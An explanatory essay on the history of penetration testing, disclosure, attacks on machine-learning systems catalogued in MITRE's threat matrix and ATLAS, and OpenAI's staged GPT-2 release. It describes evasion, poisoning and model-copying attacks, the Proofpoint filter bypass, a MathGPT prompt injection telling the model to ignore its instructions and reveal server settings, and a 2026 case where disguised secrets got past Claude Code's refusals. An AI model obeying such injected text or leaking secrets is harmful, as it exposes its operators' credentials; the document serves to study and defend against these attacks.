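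Some months later, real intruders got into Pentagon computers in an incident the military called Solar Sunrise. A Department of Defense briefing on the incident listed unresolved legal questions, the lack of an effective warning system and inadequate detection of intruders, and concluded that Solar Sunrise had confirmed the findings of the exercise. This probably made the exercise's results harder to dismiss, because real intrusions could not be explained away as a product of simulation, as the sunken fleet in Millennium Challenge could.

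Martelle writes that Eligible Receiver led directly to what would eventually become U.S. Cyber Command, the military command for operations on computer networks. Other accounts often claim that it led directly to Cyber Command itself. In December 1998 the Defense Department created the Joint Task Force – Computer Network Defense, its first joint command for such operations. The task force changed its name and mission twice and became part of Strategic Command. Cyber Command then absorbed the task force's successor.

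The exercise therefore deserves much of the credit for the task force, along with Solar Sunrise. It did not lead directly to Cyber Command, which began work in 2010, after a serious breach of classified military networks in 2008 had given the Pentagon a more immediate reason to create it. Some reform was already under way in 1997. Martelle writes that the exercise "accelerated" existing plans for a scale of alert levels for computer networks.

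### How a penetration test works

Over the following decades, security firms and government teams settled on a common procedure. It begins by setting the scope, meaning the systems the testers may attack. Anything outside it remains untested. Karger and Schell, for example, did not try to get past the locks and guards because everyone already knew these were weak, and they did not examine the system's administrative interfaces.

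The rules of engagement set out what the testers may do and at what hours, how they must handle private data they find, and whom to call if something breaks. They also record the owner's permission, without which the test would be a crime. *OSSTMM 2.1* (Herzog, 2003), a manual for security testers, includes a structure for such rules.

The threat model determines what kind of attacker the testers imitate. The red team at Sandia, an American national laboratory, asks a company's executives about their "worst nightmares" to learn what they most want to protect, according to Sandia's *Keep telling yourself*. Testers today can also consult ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques that real attackers have used.

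For the attack itself, Weissman recommends the Flaw Hypothesis Methodology, which students still learn in UC Davis' *ECS 235A, Computer and Information Security* (2025). Testers study the system, guess where it might be weak, test the guesses, and look for other flaws like those they confirm. Karger and Schell had worked in much the same way. For example, they guessed that the developers had not finished their audit, drawing as much on their knowledge of how programmers behave as on their knowledge of the machine.

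The testers then report each flaw in enough detail for the owner to reproduce it. UC Davis teaches that a test's documentation and conclusions matter more than whether the testers got in. The owner usually makes the repairs. Finally, the testers try again, because a repair can block the reported attack without fixing the underlying mistake, or can introduce a new one.

### The case against "penetrate and patch"

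Critics have objected to this cycle, which they call "penetrate and patch", since the practice began. Anderson argued that the results depend on the skill of the team, and that if a team finds nothing, the security of the system is unknown. Karger and Schell agreed that a tiger team can show that flaws exist but can never prove that there are none. Their trap doors are an extreme example of flaws that ordinary testing would miss. The key to the first one was 72 bits long, so trying every possible key at a billion a second would take about 150,000 years.

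A failed attack by a skilled team with plenty of time does lower the odds of a serious flaw, just as it does when a red team attacks a military plan. Testers can sometimes even estimate how many flaws they missed, using a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws and a second team, working separately, finds 15, of which 10 are also on the first team's list. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so if it also found half of all flaws, there are about 30 in total. The teams found 25 different flaws between them, so about five remain. The method assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find, but some are harder, so the estimate is usually too low. It also can't show whether the system contains a well-hidden trap door.

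The critics' alternative is to design systems that can be proved secure. Teams built such security kernels, but Karger and Schell complained in 2002 that the main commercial products did not use them. Vendors believed that customers would not pay for the extra assurance, while customers said that nobody had offered it. Systems had also become much harder to prove secure. Karger and Schell calculated that an example security policy for one version of Linux was more than two and a half times the size of the entire core of Multics in 1973.

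Defenders of testing can therefore reply that it is often the only check a system will get, and that it can disprove a claim of security. Honeywell had said that Multics was secure enough, and a single break-in refuted that. Karger, who by then worked for an IBM group that did penetration tests, accepted that they find some kinds of flaws that can then be fixed. He and Schell objected to people treating a clean result as proof of security. The critics are right about what a test can prove, and the dispute is mostly about how owners use the results.

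### Giving defenders time

Anyone who finds a flaw in a widely used system has to decide whom to tell. Publishing it at once warns users but also helps attackers, who may exploit the flaw before the maker can repair it. Keeping it secret leaves users exposed to anyone else who finds it. Karger and Schell criticised the managers of penetrated systems for hiding the details, arguing that secrecy would not stop a sophisticated attacker and kept others from working on a solution. They held back their own report until all the holes it described had been repaired.

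Others around Multics also shared such information within a small circle. In February 1974 Jerome Saltzer of MIT sent 19 named people, including Schell, his *Revision 6 of the list of Multics security holes*, which listed verified flaws still unfixed in MIT's system.

Security researchers now usually follow coordinated disclosure. They report a flaw privately to the maker, give it time to prepare a repair, and publish the details when the repair is ready or an agreed period runs out. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, normally allows 90 days. The deadline exists because a maker that faces no publicity may delay the repair. In September 1973 Karger and Schell demonstrated a flaw in the 6180 to Honeywell by making an unauthorised message appear on the operator's console at its Phoenix plant. Honeywell did not identify the cause until March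 1974.

Coordinated disclosure works best when one maker can fix the flaw and users can install the fix. OpenAI had no such fix to wait for when it delayed the release of GPT-2 in 2019, because it worried about what people might do with a model that worked as intended.

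## Red teams for machine learning: the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix of 2020

Karger and Schell broke into Multics by finding mistakes its programmers had made. Attackers have other ways into a machine-learning program, because nobody writes its rules by hand. A spam filter, for instance, learns from thousands of emails that people have sorted which words are suspicious. Researchers call the study of attacks on such programs adversarial machine learning.

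### Fooling, poisoning and copying a model

In an evasion attack, someone alters an input so that the program misreads it. Charles Clancy of MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the American government, gave an example in an interview published by MITRE: someone puts a sticker on a stop sign, and a self-driving car reads it as a speed-limit sign.

The change can be much smaller than a sticker. Suppose a simple program looks at a photo of 10,000 pixels, multiplies the brightness of each (from 0 to 255) by a weight of either 0.002 or −0.002, and reports a stop sign if the total is above zero. For one photo the total is 15. An attacker who knows the weights darkens each pixel with a positive weight by 1 and brightens the rest by 1. Each change moves the total by 0.002, but all 10,000 move it in the same direction, so it falls by 20, from 15 to −5, and the program no longer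 reports a stop sign. A person would see no difference. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the total by about 0.2. Real image-recognition programs are more complicated, but many small changes can add up in much the same way.

In a poisoning attack, someone corrupts the examples that a machine-learning program learns from. A spammer could open a thousand email accounts, send them advertisements and mark each one "not spam", until a filter that learns from its users lets the advertisements through. MITRE's catalogue of attacks (2026) includes a real case from 2020. An unidentified person used a code-rewriting tool to turn one piece of ransomware (malicious software that locks a victim's files) into many variants, and uploaded them to VirusTotal, a site where security companies share suspicious files. Most of the variants did not run, but several companies'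 products began to classify them as ransomware.

An attacker can also copy a model by sending it many inputs and training a new model on the answers. In 2020 a research group at Berkeley did this with online translation services, which anyone can query, and its copy came close to the quality of the commercial services. The group then looked for sentences that confused the copy and tried them on the real services. Some made Google Translate and Systran produce vulgar words or leave sentences out. Microsoft reported the same year that attackers usually stole models as a step towards fooling them.

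### Corporate red teams and Microsoft's survey

Microsoft set up a red team for its AI systems in 2018. By 2020 Facebook and MITRE also had AI red teams, and Facebook's looked for ways to confuse or get past the company's own models. The Azure Trustworthy Machine Learning team, in Microsoft's cloud-computing business, regularly tested the security of important models and worked with product developers.

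In one exercise, this team and the Azure red team set out to disrupt one of Microsoft's own internal services. They gathered information about the model behind it, used a valid account to get into the network, and found the model file and its training data. They could then search for inputs that fooled the model on their own copy, where nobody would notice the failed attempts, and send the successful ones to the real service. Finding these inputs required people who understood machine learning, while the steps leading up to it were ordinary penetration testing.

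Ram Shankar Siva Kumar of Microsoft and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations, from small firms to large companies and governments, for *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020). Twenty-five said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. The organisations feared poisoning most, according to *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a later survey of practitioners. But security analysts in particular tended to see attacks on machine learning as a future problem.

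The figure of 25 in 28 comes from a small group judging its own readiness, and Microsoft, which sells cloud services for machine learning, had a commercial interest in the subject. Later interviews suggest a similar lack of readiness, though. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) cites a study of 72 participants by Boenisch and colleagues, who found that machine-learning practitioners knew little about security threats because they prioritized making the product work.

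The evidence that machine-learning systems were under attack was weaker than the evidence that organizations were unprepared. Microsoft said it had seen a notable increase in attacks on commercial systems over four years but gave no count. Clancy thought people often overstated the risks of AI, and he repeated a power-industry saying that squirrels are the electric grid's most dangerous adversaries. He said AI was not usually an adversary's first choice of target.

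### How to read the matrix

Microsoft, MITRE and eleven other organisations, including IBM, Nvidia, Bosch and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, released the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix on 22 October 2020. They wrote it for security analysts, who watch a company's systems for intruders. They modelled it on ATT&CK, the catalogue of real attackers' techniques that MITRE had released in 2015, so analysts could read the new matrix without learning a new system. Dark Reading's *Microsoft & Others Catalog Threats to Machine Learning Systems* cites a 2020 survey in which more than 80 per cent of companies used ATT&CK in responding to attacks.

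In ATT&CK, each column is a tactic (a goal of the attacker), and the entries below it are techniques for achieving that goal. MITRE's *Adversarial ML Threat Matrix* (2020) had seven columns.

| Column | What the attacker wants | One of the entries |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Learn how the target uses machine learning | Collect data similar to the target's own |
| Initial access | Get into the system | Supply a ready-trained model with a hidden backdoor |
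| Execution | Run harmful code | Hide the code in a model file that the victim will open |
| Persistence | Keep access over time | Alter the permissions of an account |
| Evasion | Avoid detection | Change an input so that the model misclassifies it |
| Exfiltration | Take data or the model out | Reconstruct training data from the model's answers |
| Impact | Do the intended damage | Overload the service until it stops working |

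Each heading refers to the machine-learning system, so persistence means keeping access to the model or the computers that train it. An attack usually moves from left to right across the matrix but can skip columns. Evasion attacks appear under both evasion and impact because fooling a model may be a step towards another goal, such as getting past a malware detector to steal files, or the goal itself, such as making a car misread a sign.

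Colours in the matrix showed where each technique came from. White entries, such as phishing, came directly from ATT&CK and work against any computer system. Orange entries, such as poisoning, apply only to machine learning. Putting both in one table was useful because an analyst who knew only one kind would miss part of an attack that combined them, like the one on Azure.

MITRE acknowledged that the matrix contained only known techniques, did not prescribe defences and did not rank the risks. A company could use it as a checklist of known attacks.

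### One attack from first step to last

The attack on Proofpoint, an American company that filters email for businesses, shows how the entries fit together. Will Pearce and Nick Landers of the security firm Silent Break Security presented it at a conference in 2019. MITRE's current catalogue divides it into five steps and lists each under a tactic.

The attack began when the researchers noticed that Proofpoint included its model's scores for an email in the email's header, the block of technical information that most readers never open. The rest of the attack depended on this ordinary design mistake, which involved no machine learning.

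They next needed access to the model, which they already had because anyone who can email a Proofpoint customer can get a score. They sent many emails and collected the results.

They then prepared the attack by building a copy of Proofpoint's scoring model. They picked the header score that best reflected how safe Proofpoint had rated the email. It ran from about 1 to 999, and safer emails scored higher. They trained a small neural network to predict this score from the words in each email, ignoring word order.

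With the copy on their own computer, they could test as many words as they liked without sending anything to Proofpoint. They found that "calculation", "asset" and "tyson" raised the score, while "software", "99" and "unsub" lowered it. The word "tyson" is not plausible evidence that an email is honest, so the model had presumably picked up a coincidence in its training emails.

In the final stage, impact, the researchers used what they had learned to write malicious emails that scored well with the real filter and got through.

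The flaw received an entry in the public register of software vulnerabilities. Proofpoint could remove the scores from the header, but that alone would not change which words the model associated with legitimate email. A more patient attacker could still send test emails and see which ones arrived.

### The eight published cases and GPT-2

MITRE's *Case Studies Page* contained eight cases, including those of Azure, Proofpoint and the translation services. In another case, MITRE's red team used a specially designed printed pattern to make a commercial face-identification service mistake one person for another. Microsoft's red team fooled a new product with images altered in ways people could not see.

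The cases are weak evidence for the page's claim that attacks were happening outside laboratories. Three were red-team exercises, and researchers without hostile aims carried out four others. People set out to do harm in only one, in which Twitter users coordinated in 2016 to teach offensive language to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations. Microsoft shut Tay down within a day. In the Clearview AI case, a researcher got into the face-recognition company's private code through a badly configured server, without using any machine-learning technique.

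In December 2020 MITRE added a case that provided better evidence. Two people in China had bought face photographs and identity details on the black market, turned the photographs into videos with blinking eyes, and fed the videos to the face-recognition system of Shanghai's tax office. They set up a shell company, issued false invoices and collected $77 million.

The replication of GPT-2 was among the original eight case studies. OpenAI was still holding back the largest version when researchers at Brown University trained a model of similar ability from public information and released it. MITRE counted the replication itself as the attack, although nobody broke into OpenAI's computers, queried its model or obtained its parameters. The current catalogue records only that the researchers read OpenAI's publications, gathered data and a similar public model, obtained computing time and trained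 their own model. None of these steps falls under the impact category.

In a September draft, MITRE (2020) distinguished replication from model stealing, in which an attacker queries a model carefully enough to produce a copy about as good as the original. Replication generally produces a rougher copy. GPT-2 fitted the project poorly, because the same case-studies page asked contributors for attacks that compromised the confidentiality, integrity or availability of commercial systems in use. Such attacks expose a system's secrets, make it work incorrectly or stop it from running. GPT-2 was a research model, and the students' replication neither stopped it from working nor exposed anything OpenAI had stored.

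MITRE's concern is instead that someone with bad intentions could have done the same and used the copy for harmful purposes before the security community was ready. The matrix had columns for harm to a model and its owner, but none for harm that people might cause with the help of a working model.

### From the matrix to ATLAS

In spring 2021 MITRE, Microsoft and their partners released a second version, renamed MITRE ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems). Eidson reports in *MITRE ATLAS Takes on AI System Theft* that Cardiff University, McAfee, Palo Alto Networks and others contributed to it, and that Microsoft had begun to automate parts of the framework for testing its own systems.

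ATLAS had 66 techniques and 33 case studies by September 2025, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). By July 2026 it had 16 tactics, and its case studies were numbered up to 67. Fourteen of the tactics have counterparts in ATT&CK. The other two, gaining access to a model and staging an attack on it, cover the kind of work Pearce and Landers did between finding the scores and sending the malicious emails. MITRE now also labels techniques by the evidence for them, separating those that researchers have shown to work in a study from those that criminals have used, which answers some of the doubt about the original cases.

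Much of the recent growth concerns language models and AI agents, which are programs that use a model to take actions such as running commands or changing files. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques from a single project and a move to monthly updates. One common technique is prompt injection, in which an attacker writes text that makes the model disregard its instructions. In an early case, a user of MathGPT, a website that used GPT-3 to write programs that solved math problems, told the model to ignore its instructions and display the server's settings. The site ran the resulting code and revealed the secret key it used to pay for GPT-3.

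In 2026, Microsoft researchers found a way to make Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, reveal secrets when working inside the code-hosting service GitHub. The method disguised the secrets so that they got past both the model's refusals and GitHub's scanner for leaked secrets. The researchers told Anthropic on 29 April, and on 5 May Anthropic blocked the agent from reading the sensitive files. Coordinated disclosure worked here much as it does for ordinary software, because Anthropic could fix the program around the model without changing the model.

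### Whose harm the red teams looked for

In April 2020, six months before the matrix appeared, Miles Brundage of OpenAI, Shahar Avin and colleagues published *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, on how developers could support their safety claims with evidence that outsiders can check. Among other measures, they recommended that AI developers run red-team exercises on their systems and share their methods and tools, reasoning that developers struggle to foresee limitations and risks that a malicious person might exploit. These exercises had a broader purpose than protecting a model from attackers, but the paper did not specify which abilities to test or what result should stop a release.

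The red teams behind the matrix asked whether an outsider could fool, corrupt, steal or disable a company's model. They did not ask what the model could do to the world. By their standards, a language model that correctly told someone how to make a poison had no security flaw, because it had not leaked confidential information, worked as designed and stayed available. Pin-Yu Chen, an IBM researcher who contributed to the matrix, told TechTalks for *The security threat of adversarial machine learning is real* (2020) that companies should put their models through something like a car maker's crash test. This test, too, was meant to measure how well a model withstood attack.

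Later writers disagree about how much of the security tradition AI red teaming should keep. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, argue that AI red teaming is a specialised form of computer-security red teaming and that the two should merge. They draw on a review of 69 papers on computer-security red teams and 99 on AI red teams. None of the computer-security papers reported an attack on an AI component, and none of the AI papers reported agreeing a scope with the owner beforehand or attacking the surrounding software. Real attackers take whichever route is easiest, so a team that tests only one part of a system does not imitate them well.

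Sinha and colleagues also describe the opposing view, that AI differs in kind from other software and needs its own arrangements for reporting flaws, because security practices would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. Majumdar and colleagues agree that AI teams should borrow from security, and think frameworks like ATT&CK could structure and automate much of what is now called AI red teaming. But they complain that security teams, and later AI teams, turned red teaming into a purely adversarial exercise. They want red teams to start before a system is built, by asking whether AI is needed at all and how people might misuse it. General Cash had also wanted red teams to start early.

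Sinha and colleagues treat imitating an adversary as the defining feature of red teaming, while Majumdar and colleagues treat it as only one way to test assumptions. Much of the security procedure carries over to dangerous capabilities, including the threat model, the written rules and the repeated test after every change, but the victims are different. Sinha and colleagues write that traditional security red teams are mainly concerned with harm to organisations, such as lost money or reputation, and that AI adds harms to people outside the organisation. This supports the narrower reading of what the teams of 2020 were doing.

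Guidance for AI red teams has since given more attention to misuse. In July 2026 MITRE added advice to ATLAS that AI red teams document the possible consequences of misuse, although the exercises it describes still measure how attacks affect the AI system. Sinha and colleagues go further and advise security teams to consult chemists or virologists when an exercise covers AI-assisted weapons, expertise that none of the eight cases from 2020 would have required.

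## OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019

The companies behind the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix wanted to protect their models from attackers, but other researchers had already begun to worry that attackers would use such models. In February 2017, specialists in AI, computer security, drones and autonomous weapons met for a workshop in Oxford, and a year later 26 researchers published the conclusions in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018). The report covered technology that already existed or seemed plausible within five years. The researchers expected AI to make familiar attacks cheaper, so that more people could carry them out against more victims, and to make some new attacks possible.

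Brundage and colleagues gave propaganda as one example. At the time, many political bots were fake accounts that a person ran in large groups with little automation. They expected that software, which already wrote routine financial and sports reports, could soon write and publish fake news stories and aim messages at the readers most likely to believe them. They thought authoritarian governments would benefit even if the stories only made people trust everything online a little less.

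Brundage and colleagues' ideas about publishing had the most direct bearing on GPT-2. They asked whether machine-learning researchers, who normally put their papers and code online for anyone to use, should sometimes withhold or delay work, as security researchers do with a flaw that the maker has not yet repaired. They suggested assessing risks before publication, sharing some results only with trusted organisations, and letting customers use a system through a central service without giving them a copy. OpenAI tried the first two with GPT-2 and the third with GPT-3. They also warned researchers not to use fear of misuse as an excuse for commercial secrecy, and asked anyone who departed from openness to explain why in public. Miles Brundage, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the report, were among the seven people who signed OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement a year later.

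### Four releases in nine months

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*, which included a selection of sample texts, among them a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. On topics that are common on the web, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, the model wrote a reasonable passage about half the time. At that rate, three attempts would produce at least one reasonable passage about seven times out of eight. The model could do badly on technical subjects.

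OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others, fill social media with abusive or fake posts, and automate spam and phishing, so it published only the smallest version. It wrote that it was not sure this was the right decision. It knew that some researchers could reproduce the full model, but hoped to limit how many would do so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences.

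| 2019 | Largest version public | Share of full size | Also published | Still held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | 8% | A technical paper and code for generating text | The three larger versions, the training data and the training code |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Sample texts from all four versions, part of the training data and a simple detector | The two larger versions, except from partners |
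| August | 774 million | 50% | A report on the first six months and a model legal agreement | The largest version, except from partners |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | A better detector and an updated report | Most of the training data |

OpenAI at first gave the sizes of the three smaller versions as 117, 345 and 762 million and later corrected them.

In the February post, OpenAI promised to discuss its release strategy again in six months but gave no schedule for the larger versions. In a May update, it introduced the term "staged release" for its decision to publish larger models one at a time, so that people could study each one and the effects of its release. It judged the 355-million-parameter version riskier than the first but much less risky than the largest, and thought many others could already train something similar. It had also weighed how easily users could get coherent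 text from each size, how much human help this took, when others were likely to publish copies, and how much demand there was for harmless uses, though it was still uncertain about some of these factors.

In May, OpenAI published roughly two million texts generated by GPT-2, about 250,000 for each combination of model size and sampling setting, as a way to help defenders more than attackers. Researchers could use the texts to study the withheld models' output and build detectors, but could not generate new text with them.

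By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but nobody had yet published a full-size copy. OpenAI took this as a sign that laboratories could coordinate. Some of its other evidence gave it reason for caution, especially a Cornell survey in which people believed GPT-2's news stories almost as often as real ones. It still published the 774-million-parameter version because it had seen little sign of misuse and many useful applications, such as programs that complete code or correct grammar. It planned to release the largest version within a few months unless a partner's findings or malicious use of the new version gave it reason not to.

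### Who might misuse it, and who was watching

Solaiman and colleagues, who wrote the August report and its November update, sorted potential misusers into three tiers by their skill and resources.

The lowest tier is people with little skill or money, who may have a political cause or just be curious. They can type malicious prompts into a model or try to corrupt one that learns from its users, as Twitter users did with Tay.

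People in the middle tier can program and have the means to build a malicious product, such as a spam tool or a bot that floods forums. Programmers had already built Reddit and Discord bots on GPT-2 and shared the code. Solaiman and colleagues saw a high potential for abuse because malicious groups organise on the same sites. However, they thought turning code like this into a working malicious system would take a long time.

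The top tier consists of advanced persistent threats, which are well-funded groups that often work for a state and pursue a goal for years. Solaiman and colleagues thought these groups were the most likely to have both the resources and the motivation to misuse GPT-2.

OpenAI looked for misuse by monitoring websites and anonymous forums whose users had spread disinformation or organised hate campaigns. It also consulted security experts and officials in defence and intelligence. It found people discussing misuse and a few announcing plans, but nobody sharing malicious code. Those who discussed misuse showed little understanding of machine learning, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the early interest to press coverage of the February announcement, so OpenAI's own warning had probably attracted some of the people it was worried about.

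In November, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no sign that anyone had written code to do this.

The lack of visible misuse on these forums is reasonable evidence about amateurs. If someone had posted a working spam tool built on GPT-2, OpenAI would probably have noticed, and it had said that such a discovery would affect the timing of its releases. The forums provide very weak evidence about states, because intelligence services do not plan their operations on public message boards. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that state groups are hard to observe even with expert help, that OpenAI could not devote significant resources to fighting them, and that governments and specialised companies were better placed to do so. They also knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language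 models. None of this shows that a state was misusing GPT-2 in 2019, and treating the lack of evidence as a sign of hidden activity would repeat Team B's mistake about Soviet submarine detection.

The monitors also had to catch people planning misuse, because nobody would recognise a skilled propagandist's posts as machine-written. Most people could get only the smaller versions of the model until November, so the quiet forums showed what amateurs did with weaker models over a few months. Solaiman and colleagues expected more misuse by amateurs once someone built an easy interface, but they could not predict when that would happen. They compared such an interface to the DeepFakes app, which let unskilled people put one person's face on another's body in a video, and to LOIC, a program that let them join in attacks that overload websites.

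### The research partnerships

OpenAI gave four institutions access to the larger versions of GPT-2 before releasing them publicly. Cornell University studied whether people believe machine-written disinformation, and the Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism studied how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon examined the model's biases, and the University of Texas at Austin examined whether statistical methods could still detect its output after fine-tuning. Some partners received the model itself, while others could use an interface that returned text without giving them the parameters.

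A partner that signed OpenAI's agreement could use the model free of charge, but only for research purposes listed in an annex. It could not pass the model on or use it commercially. It had to report on its progress every four weeks and send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher. OpenAI could block publication, but only on safety grounds. The agreement limited OpenAI's liability but not the partner's.

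This gave OpenAI some control over research that would inform its own decisions. The agreement, at least as OpenAI summarised it, did not provide for an outside referee, so a partner with an embarrassing result would have had to rely on OpenAI to interpret "safety grounds" narrowly. OpenAI does not seem to have used the clause to suppress unwelcome findings, since it printed Middlebury's as an appendix to its own report.

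The arrangement was also slow because each agreement took detailed negotiation, and Solaiman and colleagues concluded that no standard contract would suit everyone. They suggested vetting researchers once and then giving them access to several models on the same terms, as some genetics projects do with their data. They noted that each added partner would increase the risk of a leak, but that a short list would disadvantage researchers without large computers of their own.

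### Publicity, open science and precedent

Researchers began arguing about the decision within hours of the announcement. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, described the reaction among academic language researchers as largely negative. Many thought the model was nothing special and suspected OpenAI of withholding it to attract press coverage. In one of the tweets Packt Hub collected from the first two days, the machine-learning researcher Anima Anandkumar accused OpenAI of hyping its work, spreading fear and making it harder for others to reproduce the results. Another researcher, Eric Jang, thought the decision would be worthwhile even if it only got people talking about malicious use.

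Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher, set out the critics' case in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (The Gradient, 2019). He distinguished destructive technology, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive technology, such as photo editing. He argued that governments have to restrict access to destructive technology because knowing about a bomb does not protect anyone from it, but that deceptive technology loses most of its power once everyone knows about it. Stalin could erase his enemies from photographs because few people knew this was possible, whereas a public that knows about Photoshop is much harder to fool. Zhang therefore wanted people to see what GPT-2 could do. He also feared that other laboratories would follow OpenAI and end the open sharing that had helped the field progress so quickly. If OpenAI wanted a delay, he argued, it should commit to a release date.

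Zhang also thought the samples were too incoherent to be directly useful to a malicious person. He weakened this point after Alec Radford of OpenAI told him he had linked to the wrong set of texts. The unselected samples were much closer to the hand-picked stories than he had believed.

Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, replied in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* (2019). He worried less about long fake articles than about astroturfing, or faking popular support. A campaign of fake comments to the American telecommunications regulator had been easy to spot because the comments used nearly the same format. A language model could write thousands of different short comments, which need not be very coherent. Zelikman doubted that awareness would help much. Websites could make users prove who they were, or people could listen only to those they already trusted,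 but the internet would lose something valuable either way.

Zelikman makes the stronger argument. Zhang's comparison works for a single forged story, which a wary reader can check, but less well for a thousand invented opinions, because a reader who distrusts all of them will also ignore the real people in the discussion. However, this argument concerns what language models could eventually do, and Zelikman admitted that copies of GPT-2 would probably be online within months. He also accepted that large companies and governments, which had the most to gain from the model, could train their own.

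The defenders therefore argued mainly that staged release would set a useful precedent. Zelikman thought researchers should practise on a case with modest stakes before a dangerous one arose. Clark told MIT Technology Review, in *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought staged release had done little good in this case, because the model was so easy to copy, but might help future projects. Oren Etzioni, whose Allen Institute for AI had adopted a similar policy for its own model, Grover, applauded the intention but questioned "all the fanfare".

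The charge that OpenAI wanted publicity is hard to settle, because a company can sincerely worry about a product and also enjoy the attention. OpenAI did give its reasons publicly, as the 2018 report had asked of anyone who withholds work. How good those reasons were depended largely on how easily others could copy the model.

### Two copies and one publication

In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, described his attempt to copy GPT-2. He had taught himself machine learning and spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money on the project. Google gave him free computing power through a programme for researchers, including about a week on a machine that he described as more powerful than the one OpenAI had used. He had already published a model slightly larger than OpenAI's 355-million-parameter version, and he said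 it was the largest GPT-2 model then available to the public.

On 6 June 2019 Leahy announced that he would publish the full-size model on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. Clark, Radford and Jeff Wu of OpenAI talked to him for an hour, which made him reconsider some points but did not change his mind. Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI safety, then persuaded him with an argument that did not depend on GPT-2 being dangerous. Leahy wrote in *The Hacker Learns to Trust* (2019) that someone will eventually build something truly dangerous, and that by then researchers must be used to respecting one another's safety concerns, even mistaken ones. If they mock people who delay a release, or publish ahead of them, everyone will feel pressure to cut corners. On 13 June he decided not to publish.

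Leahy gave up little by withholding his copy of GPT-2, because it turned out to be weaker than the smallest version OpenAI had released. A commenter on the online forum LessWrong called his decision purely symbolic. Leahy replied to such doubts in an *Addendum* (2019) that someone might still use his model as a shortcut to a better one, and that releasing it would undermine his message anyway. According to Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy*, he later co-founded the research group EleutherAI and the AI safety company Conjecture.

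In August, soon after OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University released a replica of the 1.5-billion-parameter version, which OpenAI was still withholding. *OpenGPT-2* reported that the two were master's students with no experience of language modelling. They adapted the published code for Grover and rebuilt the training data from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Google donated the computing, which would have cost about $50,000 at commercial prices. The replica scored about as well as OpenAI's model on most standard tests. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues concluded that a great many people could do the same, so OpenAI's delay offered little protection.

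They also argued that publishing would help defenders, because large language models were the best available tools for detecting text from similar models. Cohen told MIT Technology Review that OpenAI's policy slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. OpenAI's own tests later cast doubt on the claim about detection, when a detector built on a different, openly available model did better than one built on a GPT-2 of the same size. Solaiman and colleagues pointed out that a released model also helps attackers, and that no detector is perfect.

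Replication is a strong argument against staged release, but it does not apply equally to everyone. Students could supply the skill, but both teams depended on Google for computing power, which a company or state could easily have paid for and a lone forum user could not. Staged release therefore held back mainly the lower and middle tiers of actors, as Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged. Those were also the only tiers OpenAI could monitor, and it had no effective measure against state-level groups. The delay also ended for everyone as soon as one capable group published its model.

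Training costs have since fallen a long way. Willison (2024) described a program that could train a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 in 90 minutes for about $20. OpenAI had published that version on the first day, so the figure is weak evidence of how hard the withheld versions were to copy in 2019. The Brown project's dataset proved more durable than its model. In April 2023, Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reported that the dataset was being downloaded close to 500,000 times a month.

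### The decision in November

When OpenAI released the 1.5-billion-parameter version in November, it summarised its evidence in five findings, most of which were not reassuring. People found GPT-2's texts convincing. Researchers at Middlebury had shown that fine-tuning could make it write extremist propaganda. OpenAI's best detector caught about 95 per cent of its output, which the company thought too low for the detector to be used on its own. The field lacked standards for studying bias. The main evidence for release was the lack of visible misuse and a comparison between the two largest versions.

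In a Cornell study, people rated the credibility of news stories generated by three versions of GPT-2. The average scores out of 10 were 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.91 for the largest. OpenAI wrote that the small increase between the last two made it more inclined to release the largest model.

The reasoning resembles a modern test of uplift, with the 774-million-parameter version as the baseline. But people had that version only because OpenAI had released it three months earlier. By the same scores, the August version improved on its predecessor by 0.65 points, compared with 0.19 for the November version. A developer that compares each version only with the one before can go from a harmless model to a harmful one in small steps, none of which looks alarming. To avoid this, OpenAI would also have had to compare the largest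 version with what a propagandist could do without a model.

Solaiman and colleagues reported that the advantage of the largest version of GPT-2 lay mainly in its best texts. This matters more to a propagandist who generates twenty stories and publishes the best one than to a spammer who sends out everything the model writes, so the gap in average scores understates what the propagandist would gain.

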